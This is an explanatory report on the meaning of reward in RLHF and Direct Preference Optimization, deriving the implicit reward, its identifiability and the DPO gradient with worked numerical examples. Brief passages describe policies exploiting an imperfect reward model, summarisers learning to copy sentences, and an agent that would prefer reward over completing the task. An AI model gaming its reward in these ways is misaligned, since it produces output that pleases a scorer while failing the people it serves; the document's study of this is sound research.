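# What reward means in preference training without reinforcement learning

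## Reward in learning from human feedback, and the losses that leave reinforcement learning out

In preference training, engineers adjust a language model to people's judgements of which response is better. This happens after the model learns to predict text, and usually after further training on written examples of good answers. For some years the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, engineers fit a second model that gives every response a number, called the reward, then train the language model by trial and error to produce responses with high rewards.

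Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which replaces the separate reward model and the trial and error of reinforcement learning with a single loss computed on pairs of responses. They hold that the trained language model still contains a reward, and their paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The meaning of this claim depends on what "reward" meant before DPO, and in RLHF the word referred to several different things at once.

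### The language model as a policy

A language model works through text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt x and whatever part of the response already exists, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y gives the probability of the whole response:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

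This product is tiny for any response longer than a few words, so practitioners work with its logarithm, log π(y|x), which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. A language model fits this definition if the prompt counts as the situation and the response as the action. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set up their experiments this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and later work on RLHF did the same. This setup differs somewhat from ordinary reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an agent ordinarily takes a long series of actions, each of which changes what comes next, whereas in RLHF one response ends the episode and the next prompt comes from a dataset. The reward usually arrives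 once, for the whole response.

### Three steps from comparisons to a trained policy

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and engineers train the model to reproduce them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts at this stage for its InstructGPT models. One copy of the resulting model becomes the starting point of the policy, and another stays fixed as the reference model, π_ref, so that engineers can measure how far the policy has moved from it.

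The second step turns human judgement into a number. Labelers compare responses rather than score them, because Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that labelers could not give consistent fine-grained scores, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. To build the explicit reward model, engineers replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), and fit that number to the pairs.

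To get from "this one is better" to a number they need an assumption about how preferences arise, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response one underlying strength and treats actual choices as noisy evidence of it:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

In plain words, the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 about 73%, a difference of 3 about 95%. Some such allowance for noise is necessary, since the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

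−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

and it shrinks as the reward margin, the chosen reward minus the rejected one, grows.

Because the fit depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, adding 5 to all of those rewards doesn't change it. The data therefore determine the reward only up to an offset that can depend on the prompt but not on the response. The InstructGPT team had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the reward to make the labelers' demonstrations average 0.

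Only the third step is reinforcement learning. The aim is a policy that earns high reward without moving too far from the reference model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E is an average over prompts from the dataset and over responses that the policy itself produces. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

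KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], summed over all responses y

The logarithm in this sum is the log-ratio, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is log 2, or about 0.69, if the policy gives a response twice the probability that the reference model does, and about −0.69 if the policy gives it half the probability. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the responses that the policy produces, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

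According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the KL penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in fitted to a limited range of text, and an unconstrained policy will tend to find responses that the reward model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps responses varied, where the policy might otherwise settle on one high-scoring answer. In the story-continuation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, labelers judged only style, and the experimenters also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

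In practice engineers fold the penalty into the reward, so that a response earns

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

and then run a loop. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, the reference model supplies the probability needed for the penalty, and an algorithm adjusts the policy. The loop is necessary because text comes in discrete tokens, and ordinary gradient descent cannot pass through the act of drawing one. A policy gradient gets round the obstacle. In the simple form that Lambert gives, written here for a whole response, the change to the model's parameters θ is

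Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y|x)

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled response more likely. The multiplier Ψ, which comes from the reward, determines how far the update moves in that direction, or whether it moves the opposite way. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm used in both the 2019 experiments and InstructGPT, also trains a model that predicts future reward, bringing the total to four models.

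### Four jobs for one word

This procedure uses the reward model's score in four ways, each with a different standard of success.

In the policy gradient, reward is a weight on updates that determines whether a sampled response becomes more or less likely, and by how much. Its absolute level matters little. If two responses to a prompt score 2 and 3, using the raw scores as weights pushes up the probability of both. Most algorithms therefore first subtract an average, here 2.5, so that the update pushes the first response down and the second up. The difference from the average is called the advantage. The weight acts during training, and the finished policy need not contain any trace of it. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about algorithms such as PPO, discusses this difference between training and the finished policy. It reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent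 that would reliably choose getting the reward with the task undone over finishing the task with no reward. An agent can earn plenty of reward in training without being a reward optimizer in this sense.

Reward is also a model of what people prefer. The difference between two rewards represents the log odds that a labeler picks one response over the other, which can be tested against new comparisons. A reward can predict labelers' choices accurately and still misjudge quality. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 60,000 comparisons learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Their labelers liked the results very much, possibly because some of them treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

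As an objective, reward defines which policy would be best, regardless of which algorithm does the maximising or whether anyone runs one. The same team ran a controlled test in which a sentiment classifier replaced the human judge. Because they knew the reward function exactly, they could calculate the optimal policy and compare the trained policies with it. DPO is based on the fact that such a calculation is possible.

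The last use of a reward model is to score responses after training. The InstructGPT team chose their final supervised model by its reward-model score, because human ratings kept improving with that score after validation loss had begun to worsen. Two team members also spent an hour each competing to find the opening text that made plain GPT-3's responses score highest. This use requires the reward model to rank responses it wasn't fitted to, which is harder than agreeing with its training pairs.

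In RLHF, one network outputs the number used in all four roles, so people rarely need to specify which role they mean by "reward", but they do when a method trains without that network.

### DPO: what goes and what stays

For one pair of responses the DPO loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

and training lowers its average over the dataset. It has the same shape as the reward model's loss, with β times the log-ratio standing where r(x, y) stood. Rafailov and colleagues justify the substitution with a derivation from the RLHF objective.

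Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely available implementation, gives a small example of the data in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Suppose the reference model gives "blue" a probability of 0.5 and "green" 0.1. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If the policy gives "blue" 0.6 and "green" 0.05 some steps later, the log-ratios are 0.18 and −0.69. With β at 0.1, the number inside σ is about 0.09, and the loss has fallen to 0.65.

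That calculation uses only the pairs, the two models and β. The policy generates no text, and there is no scorer. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling the pairs from the reference model, but this happens once, before training, and they note that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets. The data contain no reward labels, only the fact that someone preferred "blue" to "green". The reference model does not have to stay in memory, because engineers can compute its probabilities for the whole dataset in advance.

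Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, stresses that the problem and the data are the same as in RLHF, and credits DPO above all with reducing the resources that preference training needs, so that many more people could try it. The original DPO experiments used models of at most 6 billion parameters, but Llama 3 Instruct and other popular models later used DPO or a variant of it. This report uses "direct preference loss" for any loss that trains the policy on a fixed set of preference data without sampling from the policy or using an explicit reward model.

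DPO leaves out reinforcement learning, so it is odd that its training logs report rewards. The Hugging Face trainer logs "rewards/chosen", "rewards/rejected", "rewards/margins" and "rewards/accuracies". Thinking Machines' guide to another training library shows a sample log with a chosen reward of 0.054, a rejected reward of 0.032 and a margin of 0.002. The guide defines the margin as the average difference between the two rewards, but that difference is 0.022. The scale can also be confusing. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a user reports chosen rewards rising to 15 and rejected rewards falling to −35, and asks what the numbers mean, since they cannot be probabilities.

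Hugging Face gives the logged reward as β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], a formula that makes the name "reward" more puzzling. In the DPO code that Lambert reproduces, the code computes the rewards after the loss and detaches them from the gradient calculation, so deleting those lines would not change training. Yet the loss depends only on the chosen reward minus the rejected reward, which is the quantity inside σ. The same expression also appears in RLHF with the opposite sign, as the penalty that engineers subtract from the reward to keep the policy close to the reference model.

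## How a policy comes to define a reward

RLHF uses the log-ratio as a penalty, while the logs of a DPO run report it as a reward. Both uses follow from the form of the best policy under the RLHF objective. Making a good response more likely also raises its penalty. At the optimum, reward minus penalty is the same for every response to a prompt, since otherwise moving probability from a response with a low total to one with a high total would improve the objective. If one response has a reward 2 higher than another, its penalty must also be 2 higher. Anyone who knows both models' probabilities for the two responses can therefore calculate the difference between the rewards without seeing them. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this relation between a reward and its best policy.

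### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt x and any reward r(x, y), whether or not anyone has a model that computes it. With the KL divergence written out as an average log-ratio, the RLHF objective for this prompt is

E[ r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]

where the average runs over responses from the policy π. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E[ log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β ]

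and, because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

E[ log ( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator isn't a probability distribution. Over all responses it adds up to

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

rather than to 1. Dividing by this sum, known as the partition function, gives a proper distribution,

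π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and the quantity to minimise becomes

KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x)

The policy π now appears only in the KL term, which is zero if π equals π_r and positive otherwise. So π_r is the only optimal policy.

Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work in reinforcement learning. It gives the best policy by multiplying the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. An extra β of reward multiplies a response's probability by e, about 2.7, before the rescaling. With a small β, a modest lead in reward can give one response nearly all the probability, while a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

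Engineers can't compute the best policy directly from its formula, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, the sum has about 10^470 terms. RLHF avoids the sum by trial and error, and DPO avoids it by rearranging the formula to solve for the reward.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms on both sides and solving for the reward gives

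r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

For a single response this is no progress, since the right-hand side still contains Z(x). But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it subtracts out:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log [π_r(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π_r(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] )

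Suppose the labelers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with some unknown reward r*. Then the best policy for r* satisfies this equation for every pair of responses. That policy is unknown, so Rafailov and colleagues substitute a trainable policy and adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The DPO loss for one recorded choice is the negative logarithm of that choice's probability.

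Z(x) also cancels for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to exp(r). At each stage, every term in the numerator and the denominator has the same factor from Z(x), so it cancels.

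The formula for r assumes a policy that is already optimal for r. During training, the policy is not optimal for the labelers' reward, and at the first step it is a copy of the reference model. The expression β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] then defines a reward, called the implicit reward, instead of being derived from a known one. How good this definition is depends on which rewards it can express.

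### Which rewards the log-ratio can express

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a prompt-only offset:

r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x) for some function f

This sorts all possible reward functions into classes. Functions in the same class give the same difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt, but they can differ from each other by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

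Lemma 1 of "Direct Preference Optimization" states that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities under both Plackett–Luce and Bradley–Terry, a point familiar from reward models. Lemma 2 states that equivalent rewards also have the same best policy. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels when the first is divided by the second.

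DPO depends on the match between the two lemmas. The policy and the preference data leave the same shift in the reward undetermined. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) also observe this in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a paper about attempts to remove single biases from a learned reward.

By Theorem 1, if the reference model gives every response a positive probability and β is above zero, every class contains a reward of the form β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] for some policy π. For any reward r with best policy π_r, subtracting β log Z(x) from r gives β log [π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], by the inversion above. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the result is in the same class as r. The condition on the reference model is easy to meet because the usual output layer of a language model gives every token a positive probability.

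By this theorem, the log-ratio can replace r(x, y) in the reward model's loss without loss of generality. Any pattern of preferences that an explicit reward could represent under the Bradley–Terry model can also be represented by some policy, provided the policy can be any assignment of probabilities. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, identify this freedom as a key assumption of the derivation and argue that the correspondence no longer strictly holds once training has limits such as early stopping.

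Each class also contains only one reward of this form. Suppose there were two, differing by f(x) and belonging to policies π and π′. Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Both sides must add up to 1 over all responses, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be 0. The reward that the log-ratio picks out is the one that satisfies

Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) = 1

which is to say that Z(x) = 1. The rule that probabilities add up to 1 thus sets the zero point, which the InstructGPT team had to choose by hand.

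A response has an implicit reward of 0 if the policy gives it the same probability as the reference does. The reward is positive if the policy gives it a higher probability and negative if lower, so the sign doesn't measure the response's quality. Because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to 1, raising some means lowering others. A policy that differs from the reference on a prompt therefore gives some responses a negative implicit reward, even if every response is excellent.

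### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(r) gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. These add up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each by Z gives the best policy's probabilities, about 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

This policy should score higher on the objective than any other, and we can check it against two alternatives with β at 1. Its average reward is 1.350 and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.323, so it scores 1.027. The unchanged reference model scores 0.7. A policy that always answers C earns the highest possible reward, 2, but its KL penalty is log(1/0.2), about 1.609, so it scores 0.391, which is worse than not training at all.

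Now run the calculation backwards, with only the two sets of probabilities to go on.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Best policy | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Log-ratio | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| A different reference | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Log-ratio of the same policy | 0.58 | −0.03 | −0.13 |

The log-ratios in the fourth row rise in steps of 1, just as the rewards do, but each is lower than the true reward by 1.027, which is log Z. The log-ratios therefore preserve the differences between rewards but not their absolute level. If the rewards had been 10, 11 and 12, the policy and the log-ratios would have been identical.

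The missing number, 1.027, is also the best policy's score on the objective, because the derivation shows that β log Z(x) is the highest score any policy can reach on the prompt. The implicit reward leaves out this maximum, so an implicit reward of 0.97 on one prompt and 0.5 on another doesn't show that the first response is better. Rafailov and colleagues argue that PPO needs an estimate of β log Z(x) to keep its updates from varying too much, and that the implicit reward needs no such correction because its form already excludes that term.

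The scale of the recovered reward depends on β. The policy in the table is also the best policy for rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with β at 2, because only the ratio r/β enters the formula. Someone who assumed the wrong β would get the order of the responses right but the strength of the preferences wrong. With a gap of 2 between A and C, 88% of choices go to C; with a gap of 4, 98% do. In training, the labelers' choices fix the gaps, and β determines how much the policy has to change to match them. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a gap of 2 requires log-ratios that differ by 20, which means that the odds of C against A grow by a factor of about 485 million. For real responses, this change is less extreme than it sounds because it is spread over many tokens, but it is still large.

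Two rewards can rank responses in the same order and still have different best policies, as Lamparth and colleagues stress. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 rank A, B and C in the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but with the same reference and β at 1, the best policy for the first set gives C a probability of 99.97%.

### Changing the reference

In the last two rows of the table, the policy is the same but the reference model already favours C, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for A, B and C. The log-ratios become 0.58, −0.03 and −0.13, so C goes from having the highest implicit reward to having the lowest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability of choosing C over A falls from 88% to 33%.

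Replacing π_ref with another reference π′_ref adds β log [π_ref(y|x) / π′_ref(y|x)] to the implicit reward. Unlike β log Z(x), this term depends on the response, so it doesn't cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The implicit reward is therefore defined by the policy, the reference and β together, not by the policy alone. The phrase "the reward inside the language model" is shorthand for the reward defined by all three.

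The policy's own probabilities also depend on the reference, so they can't be taken for the reward. With a reference of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and the original rewards, the best policy still gives A a probability of 0.64, though A has the lowest reward of the three. A is likely because the reference gave it a high probability, which the optimisation only partly reduced.

Here, the correct reference for a policy trained with DPO is the one used in the loss. The log-ratios fit the choices only with that reference or another that has the same ratios of probabilities. Training on the same preferences with the second reference, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, would ideally produce a different policy, about 0.019, 0.152 and 0.829. Its log-ratios against that reference are −1.68, −0.68 and 0.32, again in steps of 1. The same preferences therefore lead to the same gaps between log-ratios, but the policy that has those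 gaps depends on the reference. Once engineers have computed the gaps against the correct reference, they can use them as an ordinary reward to train another model. Which model to use as the reference in practice, for example when the original is missing, is a separate question.

### Optimality comes free

DPO's appeal rests partly on the true claim that the trained policy is the best possible policy for its implicit reward, so training has solved the reinforcement learning problem without any reinforcement learning. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because every policy is the best possible one for its own implicit reward.

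Lamparth and colleagues state as a lemma that any policy π is the best policy for its own implicit reward, β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], provided π gives no probability to responses the reference rules out. The formula for the best policy multiplies π_ref(y|x) by the exponential of the log-ratio, which is π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). The reference cancels, leaving π(y|x), which already adds up to 1, so it needs no further normalization.

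The argument above does not depend on how the policy was trained. A network with random weights is optimal for its implicit reward, and so is a policy trained on data with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. The reference model is optimal for its own implicit reward, which is zero everywhere. In the table, the same policy is optimal for a reward that ranks C first under one reference model and for a reward that ranks C last under the other.

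By the second half of the lemma, if a policy is optimal for some reward R, given this reference and this β, then its implicit reward equals R minus an offset that depends only on the prompt. This applies to policies from RLHF as well as DPO. If PPO had found the exact optimum for an explicit reward model, anyone could use the finished policy to compute the differences between that model's rewards for responses to the same prompt. But inspecting the policy alone can't establish that it is optimal for R, because it would be optimal for its own implicit reward however it was trained.

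Fitting the policy to preference pairs ties its implicit reward to people's preferences. The policy in the table gives C an implicit reward 2 higher than A's, which predicts that labelers will choose C over A 88% of the time. If they choose C only 60% of the time, the gap should be about 0.4. The implicit reward is then wrong about these labelers, even though the policy is still optimal for it. The DPO loss penalises this error. "Your language model is secretly a reward model" can mean that a policy and a reference define a function with the form of a reward, which is trivial, or that this function predicts which responses people prefer. The second claim can be false, and only data on people's choices can test it.

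### What behaviour can show about reward

The question of which rewards fit a given policy predates DPO. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. A persistent difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how many rewards fit each of a range of data sources, assuming unlimited data.

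Their framework groups rewards together if they would produce exactly the same data, because no amount of that data can distinguish them. It also groups rewards together if they lead to the same answer to whatever someone wants to compute. A data source is good enough for a purpose if any two rewards it cannot distinguish also lead to the same answer. DPO's two lemmas are an example, where the data are comparisons and the purpose is to find the KL-regularised best policy. Comparisons leave the reward undetermined up to an offset that depends only on the prompt, and this offset does not change that policy. The same data are not good enough for finding out which of two prompts received the worse answer, because that depends on the offset.

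How much we can infer about a reward from a policy depends on how the policy arose. If the policy maximises reward with no penalty, we can infer only which response is best. In the three-response example, such a policy would always answer C, and it would do the same if the rewards were 0, 0 and 0.01, or −100, 1.9 and 2. Skalse and colleagues contrast this with policies that give each action a probability that rises exponentially with how good it is. From such a policy we can recover the reward up to potential-based shaping and changes that average out over chance events in the environment. Lamparth and colleagues note that in a task that ends after one response, potential-based shaping is just the prompt-only shift.

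The regularisation in these results is an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability evenly. It is equivalent, up to a constant, to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. RLHF replaces the uniform distribution with a language model, and the reward can then be recovered relative to that model. So the KL penalty both restrains the policy and makes it possible to recover reward gaps from the finished policy. With β at zero, how much better C was than B can't be recovered from the best policy.

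Similarly, comparisons from noisy labelers can reveal more about the reward than comparisons from perfect ones. If labelers never made a mistake, their choices would reveal only the order of the responses, because C would beat A every time whether its reward was higher by 2 or by 0.01. With Bradley–Terry noise, labelers choose less consistently when the rewards are close, so how often C wins indicates the size of its lead. Skalse and colleagues add that this depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on seeing the same pair many times, and that other kinds of noise may not carry this information.

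When preference comparisons include behaviours that begin in different situations, they can fix the level of the reward except for a single constant shared by all starting points. Preference data for language models pair two responses to the same prompt, so they leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. The offset in DPO therefore comes partly from how people collect the data, and comparisons across prompts would reduce this ambiguity.

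### Planners

All of these results assume that we know the rule that leads from reward to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what can still be inferred about the reward if the rule is unknown too. They were interested in humans, whose choices reflect biases, forgetfulness and limited foresight as well as preferences. They call the rule a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Explaining someone's behaviour means finding a planner and a reward that together produce it.

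Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, there is a planner that turns the reward into the policy. The proof simply uses a planner that returns this policy whatever the reward. So even a record of what someone would do in every situation doesn't rule out any reward. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help either, though it helps with some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning.

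Other planners look less contrived than one that ignores the reward. For every pair of a planner and a reward, another pair produces identical behaviour: the reward has its sign flipped, and the planner pursues the opposite of the reward it receives. For instance, the policy in the table comes from maximising rewards of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 under the KL penalty. It also comes from minimising rewards of 1.03, 0.03 and −0.97 under the same penalty, or from a planner that always outputs 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, with a reward of zero.

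The paper's main point is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They argue that degenerate pairs, such as the fixed planner with its zero reward, are among the simplest, and that flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to a program's length. Part of the argument is semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a reasonable one. They conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which observing behaviour cannot supply.

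DPO makes two assumptions of this kind, one about the language model and one about the labelers.

For the language model, the planner is the formula for π_r with a particular reference and β. Choosing this planner determines a policy's reward up to a prompt-only offset and rules out the mirror image and the fixed planner. This fully answers the objection if the implicit reward is only a definition, because the engineers chose the reference and β themselves and nobody has to discover the planner. But it doesn't answer the objection if someone takes the implicit reward as a finding about what the network is trying to achieve, because it assumes what is in dispute. DPO training never feeds a reward into this planner to obtain a policy. It lowers a loss on preference pairs, and the resulting probabilities are compatible with the planner because any probabilities would be.

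For the labelers, the planner is the Bradley–Terry model. The idea behind it is noisy, or Boltzmann, rationality, which Armstrong and Mindermann discuss as one planner among many. Here it is an assumption about actual people, so it can be false. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work in which it led to wrong inferences because people departed from rationality in systematic ways.

Data can test whether any set of rewards fits the labelers' choices, but not whether higher rewards mean better responses. If labelers prefer C to B 73% of the time and B to A 73% of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry model they should prefer C to A 88% of the time. A figure of 60% would show that no set of rewards fits. But labelers who consistently aimed for the worse response would produce choices that fit equally well, with the sign of every reward reversed. A steady bias is a more realistic worry. Suppose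 the labelers' considered view is that A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 0, but C is much longer and its length adds 2 to its appeal when they choose. Their choices will match rewards of 0, 1 and 2 exactly, so the model will fit with no sign of the bias, and the best policy will favour C.

Lamparth and colleagues point out that, for learned rewards in general, comparisons may not distinguish a spurious feature from one that matters. An explicit reward model trained on these pairs would learn the same bonus for length, since it uses the same model of choice. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, as it applies to the labelers, therefore holds equally against RLHF, which trains a separate reward model, and DPO, which does not.

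## What drives the updates when no reward is handed out

In RLHF, the reward model scores each new response, and the score determines how the policy changes. In DPO, the gradient of the loss gives the direction and size of each step. The implicit reward can't guide training as a reward model's score does, because it comes from the policy itself and starts at zero for every response.

### The gradient of the DPO loss

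Write r̂(x, y) for the implicit reward, β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], and m for the reward margin, r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻). The loss for one pair is then −log σ(m), and its slope with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is fixed, so the margin depends on the parameters θ only through the policy, and its gradient is β [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]. Multiplying the two and stepping downhill gives the update for one pair:

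Δθ ∝ β · σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺)) · [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient in this form in the body of their paper, but the derivation in their appendix swaps the two rewards inside σ by mistake, which would give the largest steps to pairs the model already orders correctly.

The bracket sets the direction of the update, making the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Only the human label determines which response is which, so swapping the labels reverses the bracket. The σ term is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the step. The trainer calculates it from the policy and the reference model, with no further human input.

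Under the Bradley–Terry model, this weight is the probability, according to the current implicit reward, that a labeler would have picked the rejected response, so it measures the model's prediction error on the pair. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, falls to 0.05 at a margin of 3 and rises to 0.95 at a margin of −3. If 73% of labelers choose one response and 27% the other, the opposing updates cancel when the implicit reward gives the first response a 73% chance of being chosen. Training therefore fits the implicit reward to people's choices without anyone supplying a reward.

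### Compared with the policy gradient

The policy gradient in RLHF, Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y|x), also uses ∇ log π. In the earlier example, two sampled responses scored 2 and 3, so their advantages were −0.5 and 0.5. The update was half of ∇ log π for the better response minus half of ∇ log π for the worse one. DPO's first step on those two responses, with the better one labelled as chosen, has the same direction.

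After that step, a policy-gradient run samples from the changed policy, so a response that has become likely will eventually be sampled and scored. DPO training instead moves on to other recorded pairs. If it returns to this pair in a later pass, the responses and the label are the same and only the pair's weight has changed.

Outside information thus enters a policy-gradient run at every step, though it comes from a reward model that may be wrong about unfamiliar text. In DPO, all of this information is collected before training, as one choice per pair of responses. RLHF can also use prompts for which nobody has compared any responses. In the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, only PPO had such prompts, but they gave it no visible advantage when the team tested both policies on news articles instead of Reddit posts. GPT-4, as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to the dataset's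 own 36% of the time, and preferred PPO's to the dataset's own 26% of the time.

The DPO loss includes only responses that were compared. The probabilities of other responses still change, because all responses share the same parameters and their probabilities must add up to 1. However, the loss doesn't depend on which uncompared responses become more likely. The KL penalty in RLHF applies to anything the policy writes, whereas the reference model in DPO affects only the weight on each recorded pair's gradient. It can make the update from a pair smaller, but no term keeps the policy close to the reference on other text.

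### Without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises log π(y⁺|x) and lowers log π(y⁻|x) without such a weight. On Reddit posts, the trained model's summaries were almost entirely the word "when", repeated dozens of times. The team attributed this to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities and left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

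The published evidence for this collapse is two printed samples, but the reason for it is general. A log-probability has no lower limit, so an unweighted loss keeps falling as long as the rejected response becomes less likely, and the push to make it less likely never weakens. In DPO, by contrast, the weight on the update is below 1% at a margin of 5. The number that the model computes from itself therefore serves to limit the updates rather than to define what is good.

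### A falling chosen response

The weight depends only on the margin, which can grow in more than one way. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-probabilities of one pair change as follows during training.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability at the start | −50 | −48 |
| Log-probability later | −52 | −60 |
| Implicit reward | −0.2 | −1.2 |

The reference model is the starting policy, so each implicit reward is 0.1 times the change in log-probability. The margin has risen from 0 to 1.0, while the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31 and the weight from 0.5 to 0.27. The model now predicts the labeler's choice with 73% confidence. But the chosen response has become about 7 times less likely. The margin is positive only because the rejected response has become about 163,000 times less likely. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the chosen response had risen to −48 and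 that of the rejected response had fallen to −56.

It may seem odd that the chosen response can fall when the update contains a term that raises it. The update also contains a term that lowers the rejected response, and both terms act on the same parameters. Let g⁺ and g⁻ stand for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step changes them in proportion to

chosen: ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻

rejected: g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²

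and the difference between them grows by ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. The dot product g⁺·g⁻ measures how much a change that raises one response also raises the other. If it is larger than ‖g⁺‖², lowering the rejected response drags the chosen one down by more than the direct push lifts it. For example, with ‖g⁺‖² = 2, ‖g⁻‖² = 16 and g⁺·g⁻ = 4, the two changes are −2 and −12, as in the table.

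In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. They traced it to pairs whose two responses have similar hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which the model predicts each next token. To measure the similarity, they sum these vectors over each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. This measure has the same form as the condition on gradients above.

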